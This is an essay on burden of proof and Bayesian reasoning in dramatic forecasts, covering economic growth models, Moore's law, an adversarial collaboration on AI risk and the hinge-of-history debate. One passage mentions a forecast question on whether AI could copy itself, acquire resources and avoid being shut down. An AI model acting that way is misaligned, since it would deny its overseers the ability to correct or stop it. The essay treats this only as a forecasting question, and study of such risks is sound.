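# Burden of proof in forecasts of dramatic change, and what failed past predictions should count for

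## What "burden of proof" means when two forecasts disagree

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for a claim. The phrase comes from law and debate, where the side with the burden loses if neither side makes its case, and people now apply it to forecasts too. One forecaster may expect the world, or a large part of it, to change much faster or further than it has in living memory (a dramatic forecast), while another expects a present level, growth rate or other pattern to persist (a continuity forecast). Listeners usually put the burden on the first forecaster. Whether they should, and how much evidence they should require, depends on probabilities they seldom state.

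People usually respond to a dramatic forecast by saying that it sounds too wild, so the arguments for it had better be very good. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) tries to explain this reaction. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, was defending a forecast of his own. He put the chance that someone would build AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He had felt the reaction himself and thought it a reasonable first response, though he eventually rejected it. He argues that people who call a claim too wild, but can't find the flaw in it, usually have in mind a simple view of the matter that makes the claim very unlikely. That view may leave a lot out, but it is still relevant, and further evidence has to overcome it.

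He gives three everyday examples. A founder announces that her startup will be the next Google, but nearly all of the perhaps millions of startups end up nothing like Google, including many whose founders expected otherwise. Someone predicts that college will be obsolete in ten years, though it has been far from obsolete for hundreds of years. A candidate for US president promises to bring both sides together, as candidates commonly do, but partisanship has kept getting worse for at least a couple of decades. In each case, the listener can start from the simple view and then ask what makes this case different, such as how this startup differs from others whose founders had the same hope, or why the coming decade should differ from all the decades in which college stayed important.

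Forecasters call the set of past cases to which they compare a new one, such as all startups, the reference class. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. The starting probability, or prior, is the probability they give a claim before they weigh the evidence particular to it, and a base rate is often the best source for it. Some of Karnofsky's examples supply a better base rate than others. There are many startups to count, but very few presidents have tried to unite the parties, and college has not become obsolete in any past decade, which gives a base rate of zero.

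### Evidence as a multiplier

What the further evidence can do depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

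odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented figures, that an investor has records of 1,000 young companies, ten of which came to dominate their markets, so the base rate is 1%. A new company has tripled its sales three years running. In the records, 80% of the eventual winners did that and 4% of the rest did, so the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:99 by 20 gives 20:99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. Counting companies gives the same answer, since eight winners and about forty others had such a run of sales, and eight out of 48 is one in six. So even with this strong evidence, the company probably won't dominate its market.

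The likelihood ratio has to multiply the odds rather than the probability. Multiplying 1% by 20 gives 20%, which is near enough here, but with a likelihood ratio of 200 the same shortcut gives 200%, where the rule gives 67%. A starting probability of exactly zero is also a mistake for the college example, because zero multiplied by anything stays zero, so no evidence could ever raise it.

Some evidence that sounds impressive has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The founder's confidence and the candidate's promise are both like this. If nearly all founders believe they will succeed, confidence is about as common among the failures as among the successes, and hearing of it should hardly change anyone's estimate. When the ratio is below 1, the evidence counts against the claim. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*,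 use this reasoning to distinguish two arguments from missing evidence. If alien craft had been visiting the Earth frequently for decades, somebody should have good footage by now, so the lack of it is evidence against the visits. Gaps in the fossil record are only very weak evidence against evolution, because fossils form only under rare conditions and biologists would expect gaps anyway.

The size of the evidential burden is the strength of evidence needed to move a claim from its starting probability to the probability a forecaster asserts. Suppose two forecasters agree on a starting probability of 10% for some large change, which is odds of 1 to 9. One says 50%, or even odds, so she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the change. The other says 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, so he needs evidence with a ratio of 11 against it. His burden is slightly heavier than hers, even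 though he predicts continuity.

This goes against a common rule of thumb that the burden lies on whoever makes the positive claim. Pigliucci and Boudry reject the rule because anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one by elementary logic, and because some negative claims plainly carry the burden. Someone who denies that the Nazis used Zyklon B in the camps has to provide evidence, while historians no longer have to prove that they did. Pigliucci and Boudry argue that the burden depends on background knowledge and the starting probabilities it supports. This seems right for forecasts, since a forecast of continuity such as "Growth will stay between 2% and 4% for the next fifty years" is also a fairly exact claim about the world.

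### The burden of justifying an action

People also use "burden of proof" to mean the duty to justify acting, or not acting, beforehand. This practical burden, which Pigliucci and Boudry call "prudential", arises when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, as when a court would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one.

The practical burden can fall on a different person from the evidential one. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) gives an example. Tim hires a handyman to clear his gutters and offers his own ladder because the handyman's is too short. The handyman asks for an assurance that it is safe. If, say, one household ladder in 500 breaks under an ordinary load, the handyman would need a great deal of evidence to claim that this one will probably break, while Tim would need almost none to claim that it will hold. But Tim has to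 justify his claim before anyone climbs. Dare and Kingsbury put the burden on him because avoiding a fall matters more here than finding out the truth about the ladder.

A listener can treat a dramatic forecast in the same way. She may give it a probability of 5%, think its author has fallen far short of establishing it, and still hold that the people whose plans the change would ruin should explain why they aren't preparing for it. These views are consistent because "burden of proof" has more than one meaning. But she still has to consider probabilities when she assigns the practical burden. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of the dispute over mobile phones and cancer, where it matters how plausible it is that low-energy radiation causes cancer at all. A regulator who considers how bad cancer is but not how plausible the link is will end up unable to permit anything.

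### From Whately to Bayes

Much of the confusion is inherited from older accounts of burden of proof. The anthology *Presumptions and Burdens of Proof* gives most prominence to a chapter from *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828) by the English logician and churchman Richard Whately. Whately advised speakers to settle at the outset which side has the presumption, which he defined as "such a pre-occupation of the ground" that a view stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it. The burden of proof then lies on whoever disputes the view. He compared a speaker with the presumption to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to hold the walls but too weak to win in the open field. He gave the presumption to every existing institution, arguing that change is not a good in itself, and he presumed against any opinion contrary to the prevailing one.

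Whately expressly denied that a presumption is "a preponderance of probability", so a forecaster who expects continuity cannot use his rule to show that dramatic change is improbable. A court presumes a prisoner innocent without holding that most prisoners are innocent; the presumption only requires the accusers to make their case first. Yet people who say that a dramatic forecast bears the burden of proof nearly always mean that the forecast is improbable.

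The presumption is also easy to shift. Whately himself held that a reformer who wants to lift a restriction can answer the presumption against change with another, that every restriction is in itself an evil, and that the restriction's defenders must then prove it necessary. He also held that in a dispute between an Anglican and a Presbyterian, each has the presumption in favour of his own church. Walker, in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, objects that the whole scheme is arbitrary. Whately let long existence establish a presumption for infant baptism and bishops, but not for church tradition, on which many theologians had relied since the seventh century. Walker thinks Whately built the system to protect his own religious beliefs. Whatever his motive, the system offers several presumptions and no rule for choosing among them, so each side will take the one that suits it, as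 forecasters can also do with reference classes.

Courts have stricter rules. Walton and Macagno, in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), distinguish the burden of persuasion, which stays with one party for the whole trial, from the burden of producing evidence on a particular issue, which can shift back and forth. The party with the burden of persuasion must meet a standard, which is the more convincing evidence in most civil cases and proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones. They borrow an example from the American jurist John Henry Wigmore, in which A wants M to invest in A's property and B wants M not to. If M stays in doubt, M keeps the money and B wins without having to argue, so A bears what Wigmore called the "risk of nonpersuasion".

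The example works because M has something to do by default, and forecasts have no equivalent. A listener who is unpersuaded that a great change is coming must still give it some probability, which could be 1% or 40%.

In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2007) start from degrees of belief instead. On their Bayesian account, an argument is stronger the more it should change how probable we think its conclusion is, and arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on their content. "Nobody has shown that this bridge is unsafe" is a good argument if engineers inspect the bridge every year but worthless if nobody has ever looked, though textbooks list both cases as the fallacy of arguing from ignorance.

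Hahn and Oaksford also think the legal idea should never have spread so far beyond the courtroom. According to Walton and Macagno, they accuse Whately of a "hasty transference" of it to ordinary argument. Walton and Macagno answer that trials and conversations share a structure. Both have a main thesis, fixed at the start, which one side must establish or the other must put in doubt, and both have smaller burdens that attach to particular claims as people make them. This answer works for the smaller burdens, since a forecaster who asserts that the pace of invention has doubled since 1950 should provide the data. It is less convincing for the main burden, which needs a standard of proof at which the case closes, because two people who put the same event at 5% and at 30% have no verdict to reach.

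### Whether probabilities make the burden redundant

A forecaster might conclude that she doesn't need the phrase "burden of proof". She can state her starting probability, give her reasons for it, update it using the likelihood ratios and report the result, without assigning a burden to either side.

Dare and Kingsbury would mostly agree. They hold that when the aim is truth, the burden generally falls on all parties alike, and their main example is a case in which doctors forgot this. In the early 1980s the profession blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report a link with a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's paper for its annual meeting, one of only eight it refused out of sixty-seven. In 1988 the two men ran a double-blind trial of antibiotics against the standard treatment, with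 clear results, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury blame the delay on doctors treating the consensus as true until overwhelming evidence came in. They admit that doctors had a practical reason to wait, even if their evidential reason was poor, because the older drugs healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks, with few side effects.

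Dare and Kingsbury argue that new and established theories carry the same burden of proof. New theories seem to need more support only because defenders of an established view have already met that burden and can point to the evidence. The same reasoning applies to forecasts, where a common error is to count evidence twice. A long record of steady growth is evidence that belongs in the starting probability, and it should not be counted again after that. The investor's company had a starting probability of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 20, which together give about 17%. A critic who accepts both numbers but treats the 20 as a 2 because the claim is so wild gets about 2%, and has counted the wildness twice. The critic may doubt that the ratio was ever 20, but then needs a reason that has to do with the sales figures. Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence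 is sound if it means that a low starting probability calls for a high likelihood ratio, but it does not justify a second discount.

So forecasters should stop treating the burden of proof as a handicap added to the probabilities, but it still has other uses. The practical burden remains because a decision needs a threshold even where a belief does not. A modest rule about who should give reasons also remains. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) distinguishes being required to have evidence from being required to provide it in discussion. Someone who denies that dinosaurs are extinct will be asked for proof, while someone who says they are extinct will not. Both need grounds for what they believe, but listeners already know the grounds for extinction, and repeating them would waste time. The paper argues that an uneven duty to provide reasons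 is therefore useful even where truth is the only aim. When two forecasters disagree, the one whose grounds are less familiar should usually begin, though she may have the better case.

It is harder to let individuals choose their own starting probability, because probability theory requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other. Pigliucci and Boudry imagine a ufologist so impressed by the number of reported sightings that he thinks any unexplained light is more likely alien than not. His beliefs are consistent, but they shouldn't persuade anyone. Pigliucci and Boudry propose taking starting probabilities from shared background knowledge instead, which in practice means the consensus of the relevant experts. They use climate science to show how the burden of proof can shift. It once lay on those who held that humans were warming the planet, and accumulating evidence moved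 it to those who deny it.

The remedy needs a consensus, though, and many dramatic forecasts lack one. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that his claims about AI neither contradicted an expert consensus nor had the support of one, since no field of experts was devoted to the subject. When experts are silent, Pigliucci and Boudry suggest in a footnote, the burden arguably rests on whoever makes the "new or interesting claim". This is a weak tie-breaker, because a claim can be both new and probable. Forecasters who start with "one in a thousand" and those who start with "one in three" have both asserted a number, and both can fairly be asked which past cases it came from.

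## Stating both forecasts so that they can be compared

Two forecasts can be compared only if they are about the same thing, so the first step in judging a dispute between forecasters is to write each forecast as an event, a threshold, a date and a probability. "AI will transform the economy" and "AI is overhyped" may not conflict, but both forecasters can give a probability that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 11 people who thought the danger from AI was high and 11 who thought it was low how likely this was. The median answer was 43% in the first group and 2% in the second, and every answer in the first group was higher than every answer in the second.

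An answer of 2% is also a forecast, since it implies a 98% probability that growth will stay at or below 15% in every year until 2070. People who deny that a change will come by 2050 can likewise say how sure they are.

The date matters because two people can agree about one year and disagree about another. Besides his figures for 2036 and 2060, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds. A critic who says it probably won't arrive by 2036 agrees with him. The event matters just as much. Karnofsky gave at least a 50% chance that transformative AI, if it came this century, would soon lead to a world in which humans are no longer the main force. If that happened, he gave at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could set up a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Using the minimum for each and multiplying, the chances are about 67% for the AI, 33% for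 the displacement of humans and 17% for the galactic civilisation. Someone who finds Karnofsky's forecast too wild should say which of these three numbers is too high.

### What is supposed to continue

A forecaster who predicts continuity also has to say what will continue. A quantity could stay at its current level, it could keep growing at the same rate, or its growth could keep accelerating as before. These forecasts are hard to tell apart for a year or two, but later they diverge enormously.

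For example, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts world output in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, in 1990 dollars. It also fits a curve to estimates of output going back to 10,000 BCE, over which growth has tended to speed up. Projections from 2019 to 2037 give very different economies depending on whether growth holds steady or keeps speeding up.

| What continues | World output in 2037 |
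|---|---|
| The level of 2019 | $74 trillion |
| Growth of 3% a year | $125 trillion |
| The long-run acceleration, on Roodman's curve | $500 trillion |

Anyone who defends one of these figures can claim to assume only that things will go on as before. The $500 trillion forecast is based on continuity, but it is also a forecast of dramatic change.

The date a chart begins largely determines which pattern of growth looks natural. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* plots the same data on the world economy twice. The chart that starts in 1950 shows a straight line, which means steady growth on its logarithmic scale, while the chart that starts in 5000 BC shows a line that steepens until it is nearly vertical. Growth of a few percent a year has lasted for about 200 years, which is longer than anyone can remember but a small part of the history of civilisation.

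Karnofsky also argues that this growth can't last much beyond another 8,000 years. At 2% a year the economy doubles about every 35 years, so in 8,200 years it would double about 234 times and reach about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Some readers objected that people could keep making life better without using more material, and Karnofsky responds to them in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. They have a point, since economic output measures value rather than weight. But improvement on that scale, with almost no further material, would be a stranger future than most dramatic forecasts describe.

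The calculation is little help in forecasting this century, though. A trend that must end within 82 centuries could easily last another 50, and if it were equally likely to end in any of the 82, the chance of it ending in this one would be about 1.2%. It could also end in several ways. Karnofsky lists stagnation, in which growth fades away; explosion, in which growth speeds up until it reaches the limits; and collapse. So the argument counts against the view that 2% growth is permanent, but a forecast of an explosion by 2060 needs other evidence.

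### Extrapolating the acceleration

Roodman's curve is one attempt to supply it. On the curve, each doubling of the economy takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. His figures imply that the next doubling after 2019 would take about nine years, then six, then four, and so on. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 28 years, and output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman then added random shocks to the model and simulated 10,000 histories. The median date for infinite output was again 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Karnofsky's summary of the work gives the dates as 2043 to 2065.

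Roodman says that infinite output is impossible, but he has an economic reason for taking the acceleration seriously. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because a richer society can spend more on improving its technology.

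Robert Solow's growth model, the standard one that economists learn, avoids this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the size of the economy. The model settles into steady growth because of that assumption. An economist who uses such a model to predict steady growth therefore has to defend the assumption, just as Roodman has to defend his.

Roodman is open about the model's weaknesses. He fitted it to the data up to a given date and checked how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above nearly all of the simulated paths, and all four figures since 1990 were lower than predicted. If the model were right, its errors would not cluster like this. Recent growth has been slower and steadier than the long-run pattern implies, and Roodman can't tell whether this is a permanent change or a pause. When he added natural resources that growth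 uses up, the model predicted a collapse instead of an explosion. His range of 16 years either side also assumes that the model has the right form. The model puts the chance that no explosion ever comes at one in 10⁶⁹, which is too confident for any claim about the economy.

An older projection shows how such a curve can fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years, and it reached infinity in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the curve did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population only began to fall behind it in about 1993. But the growth rate had peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since halved. Anyone who tracked only total population would have thought the forecast was doing well for 25 years after the acceleration had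 stopped. Forecasters who expect growth to accelerate should therefore set their threshold on the growth rate, where a failure shows up sooner.

### Explosive growth and its critics

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely explosive growth was by 2100. He defined it as growth of more than 30% a year in world output, at which the economy doubles about every two years and eight months. He had to reconcile two trends. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while growth in world output has accelerated over 10,000 years.

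Davidson thinks a single theory can explain both trends. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people with ideas. AI systems that could do nearly all human work might restore the loop, since a richer economy could build more of them. If he is right, the answer depends on whether anyone builds such systems and how quickly the economy can use them, so a forecaster can't settle the question by choosing between the trends.

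Economists have several objections. Ideas may be getting harder to find, so that each new one takes more researchers. Solow made fun of models in which a quantity becomes infinite "before Christmas". Inventions take time to spread, which rules out infinite growth but, as Roodman points out, not very fast growth. Economists also object that explosive growth should have visible beginnings, while growth in the richest economies has been slowing. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable argument against forecasts for 2036 or earlier. It is weaker against a forecast for 2080, because the systems that are supposed to cause the growth need not exist yet.

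Davidson concluded in his Open Philanthropy report that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He gave at least 10% to AI causing it this century, and at least 25% to growth of roughly 1.4% a year by 2100, a rate at which the world economy doubles about every 50 years. That leaves at most 65% for everything else, including growth at its present rate. His forecast is dramatic only in that it gives the dramatic outcome more than a tiny probability. A critic who is 99% sure that there will be no explosive growth disagrees with him, but one who is 85% sure may not.

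### When the steady trend is itself fast

It is hard to decide who bears the burden of proof in forecasts about Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Suppose that in 1995 one person expected the doubling to continue for ten years and another expected it to stop. Most listeners would have asked the second person what would end the trend, because it had held for decades, even though the first person's forecast of a 32-fold increase sounds bolder.

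A good answer to that question is that nobody can make a working transistor smaller than an atom, which also gives a rough date for the end of the trend. The doubter had the heavier burden of proof for 1997, because the limit was far off and nothing else was about to stop the trend, but the believer had it for 2095, because the doubling would have reached the limit long before then. A steady trend is good evidence about its next few steps and weaker evidence about later ones, especially if each step costs more than the last, as it has with chips.

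A forecaster who is right about the trend still has to show that it leads to the event she predicts. Someone who argued in 1995 that chips would improve 32-fold, so that offices would need half as many clerks, needed separate evidence for the claim about clerks. The same gap appears in arguments about AI. Researchers measure the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled at a fairly regular pace. A critic can accept that it will double three more times and still ask why success on those tasks would mean that AI can do original science. The forecaster has to answer that question, although a critic who claims that the trend will stop has to defend that claim.

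### Two groups answer the same questions

Rosenberg and colleagues work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. In April and May 2023 they ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement, with 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

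The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Much of this small change didn't come from the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of the risk, by their own account. A sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach 20%, because the odds at the two final medians differ by that factor.

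The groups were much closer on other questions. "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The "very bad outcomes" include extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Very bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
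| Very bad outcome, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Very bad outcome, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of these outcomes over the whole thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. (The medians for the separate periods don't add up to these totals, because a different person can be the median each time.) A good part of the apparent disagreement over whether AI is dangerous was about when these outcomes would happen. The participants would have missed this if they had debated only extinction by 2100.

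A careful definition didn't remove every ambiguity. Ezra Karger, who helped run the study, suggested in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that the two groups might agree on the arrival of powerful AI and still differ over how much more capable such systems would be. The sceptics expected a gap of centuries between powerful AI and the displacement of humans because they thought that people would keep a long tail of important tasks, that machines would be slower to master physical work, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic put the probability of this last outcome by 2100 at about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

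The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair from opposite sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The median sceptic thought a positive finding only 1% likely, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

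These numbers come from 22 people whom the researchers chose because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is not evidence about opinion in general. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence that anyone can forecast well covers periods of two years or less. Many participants also had little confidence in their own figures.

### Each side finds the other's claim extraordinary

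The sceptics and the concerned group both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, in a world that usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Humans spread across the continents, and on most of them many of the large mammals died out. This group therefore thought it was extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely beside machines much cleverer than they are.

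Their arithmetic differed in the same way. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, and each has an even chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the risk of extinction is one in 32, or about 3%. Some of the concerned listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With five of those and the same even chances, the chance of survival is about 3% and the risk of extinction about 97%. These figures are invented, but they show that the result depends on which outcome a forecaster assumes will happen unless a whole series of events prevents it. The two sides need to argue about that assumption. A forecaster who has listed the steps to disaster should also list the steps to safety and check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%.

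When the Institute published a summary online, one reader argued that the burden of proof fell on the concerned side, because nobody has ever built AI with general human abilities or a technology that could kill everyone, and anyone who expects both is predicting a break with history. Another reader added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably too weak. The second argument has some weight, though those people earned their records on much shorter-term forecasts. The first argument would also count against powerful AI, which has never existed either, yet the sceptics themselves gave it a 90% chance by 2100. They must have had some further reason for putting extinction at 0.12%, and they need to provide evidence for it.

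Neither group was likely to defer to the other. The most informative question for the median sceptic was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. One of the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. That news would not have changed the median sceptic's forecast at all.

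### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, develops in detail a continuity forecast that resembles the sceptics' doubts about how quickly people would put AI to use. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They distinguish progress in AI methods from turning those methods into useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and routines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, especially where mistakes are dangerous, with its economic effects building up over decades while people remain in control.

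This forecast predicts that societies will keep absorbing new technology at the pace they have in the past. AI systems can therefore improve very quickly without refuting it, and another record score on a test is weak evidence against it. Firms and hospitals reorganising themselves around AI within two or three years would be much stronger evidence. But "decades" is too imprecise to serve as a threshold, so a critic who wants to compare the essay with a dramatic forecast has to propose one, such as no year of world economic growth above 15% before 2050, and ask its authors how probable they think that is.

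Scott Alexander, a blogger who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argued that people had already adopted AI unusually fast, including in professions such as medicine where Narayanan and Kapoor expected caution. He also argued that a company could use AI to speed up its own AI research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt anything. The second objection is more serious, because the electric motor example concerns how quickly customers change, and a company improving its own systems doesn't have to wait for outside customers.

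Later in 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a system with broadly human abilities, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and came into use within the next few years. They still disagreed about how soon that was likely to happen, but both sides can state their answers as a date and a probability.

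## Choosing a starting probability and working out how much evidence is needed

When both sides have stated their forecasts as probabilities, a listener with a starting probability can work out how much evidence the dramatic forecast needs. For claims about the whole of history, choosing the starting probability is the hard part. Karnofsky gives a 15% to 30% chance that this is, in one sense or another, the most important century humanity will ever have. He and his critics have proposed starting probabilities for such claims that range from 1 in 20 to far below 1 in 10 million.

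### Counting centuries

The simplest method is to count centuries, since only one of them can be the most important. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries (50,000 to 5 million years), depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so the starting probability for any one of them is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. But Karnofsky also talks about a civilisation that lasts for billions of years, which would mean tens of millions of centuries and a starting probability below 1 in 10 million.

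A probability of 15% is odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.176. A starting probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. Dividing 0.176 by 1/999 gives about 176, which is the likelihood ratio the evidence needs to raise the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15%. Starting from 1 in 10 million, the required ratio is about 1.8 million.

Karnofsky says this argument comes close to capturing the main reason he used to doubt his own claim, but he thinks it overlooks how early in history we live. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive now are very near the beginning, and civilisation has gone from the first farms to computers and space probes in about 10,000 years. He finds it reasonable to expect that people will launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance that they will do so within the next 100. Either way, the chance of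 it happening in an average century of that period is about 1 in 1,000. Allowing for our early position therefore raises the starting probability 10,000-fold, and the likelihood ratio needed falls from 1.8 million to 176.

Much of that gain depends on how likely the galactic civilisation is. Someone who sees only a 1% chance of a launch in the next 1,000 centuries gets a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 and needs a likelihood ratio of about 17,600. Karnofsky adds that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that AI research is less than a century old. A forecaster should count facts like these only once, either in the starting probability or as later evidence.

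### The hinge of history

The philosopher William MacAskill sets a much heavier burden of proof in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). The title refers to the philosopher Derek Parfit's 2011 claim that "We live during the hinge of history." MacAskill wanted a version of the claim that would help donors decide when to give, so he measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Money that earns 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so altruists need a strong reason to spend it now, and living at the most influential time would be one.

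MacAskill then asks how likely it is that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. He takes his prior from the self-sampling assumption, under which a person should reason as if she were randomly selected from everyone who ever lives. For example, before considering any evidence, someone in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the 100 funniest people there. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being in the top million is one in a million trillion, about the same as dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is 1 in 100 million. Raising that probability to 10% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11 million, which he rounds to 10 million.

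MacAskill doubts that anyone has evidence like that. He notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual significance threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 3, and that a ratio of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments for a hinge of history are informal and mostly about events that haven't happened yet.

MacAskill makes a better argument in an earlier version of the essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), where he points out that people in many periods could have thought their own time was the most influential. The Chinese statesman Li Si told the ruler of Qin that the chance to unify the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". John Adams, later US president, expected the new country's institutions to last for thousands of years. MacAskill also lists the beginnings of the great religions, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the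 world wars. If impressive signs always appear in the most influential century and appear in only 1 in 100 of the others, which he considers a conservative figure, they have a likelihood ratio of 100. That raises a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

MacAskill's overall estimate in 2019 was between 0.1% and 1%, although he called it "very made-up and very unstable". Moving from that range to 15% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of between about 17 and 176. He and Karnofsky therefore end up much closer than their starting probabilities of one in millions would suggest.

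MacAskill also argues that people's influence has grown with their knowledge and will probably keep growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium, and would have had little idea how to help the distant future. People in later centuries may see us the same way. MacAskill does grant that the present is unusual, because humanity still lives on a single planet and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. These facts persuade him that the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, but not that they are alive now.

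Andreas Mogensen replies in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that the prior is so low because MacAskill builds an enormous future population into the claim. Someone who doesn't know how long humanity will last should work out the chance that this century is the most important for each possible future, then average those chances rather than the lengths of the futures. Suppose humanity has an even chance of lasting ten centuries or a million. The average is about 500,000 centuries, which suggests a prior of 1 in 500,000. But if humanity lasts only ten centuries, this century has a 10% chance of being the most important, and the 50% chance of that future makes the prior at least 5%.

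Mogensen gives the example of a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. A million people out of 7.7 billion is 1 in 7,700, and a tenth of that is 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure. Nearly all of this probability comes from futures in which few other people are left to compete for influence, so the claim is less grand than MacAskill's. It is also closer to what worried Parfit and others. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives, so, as Mogensen points out, anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction this century.

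### Priors that favour early centuries

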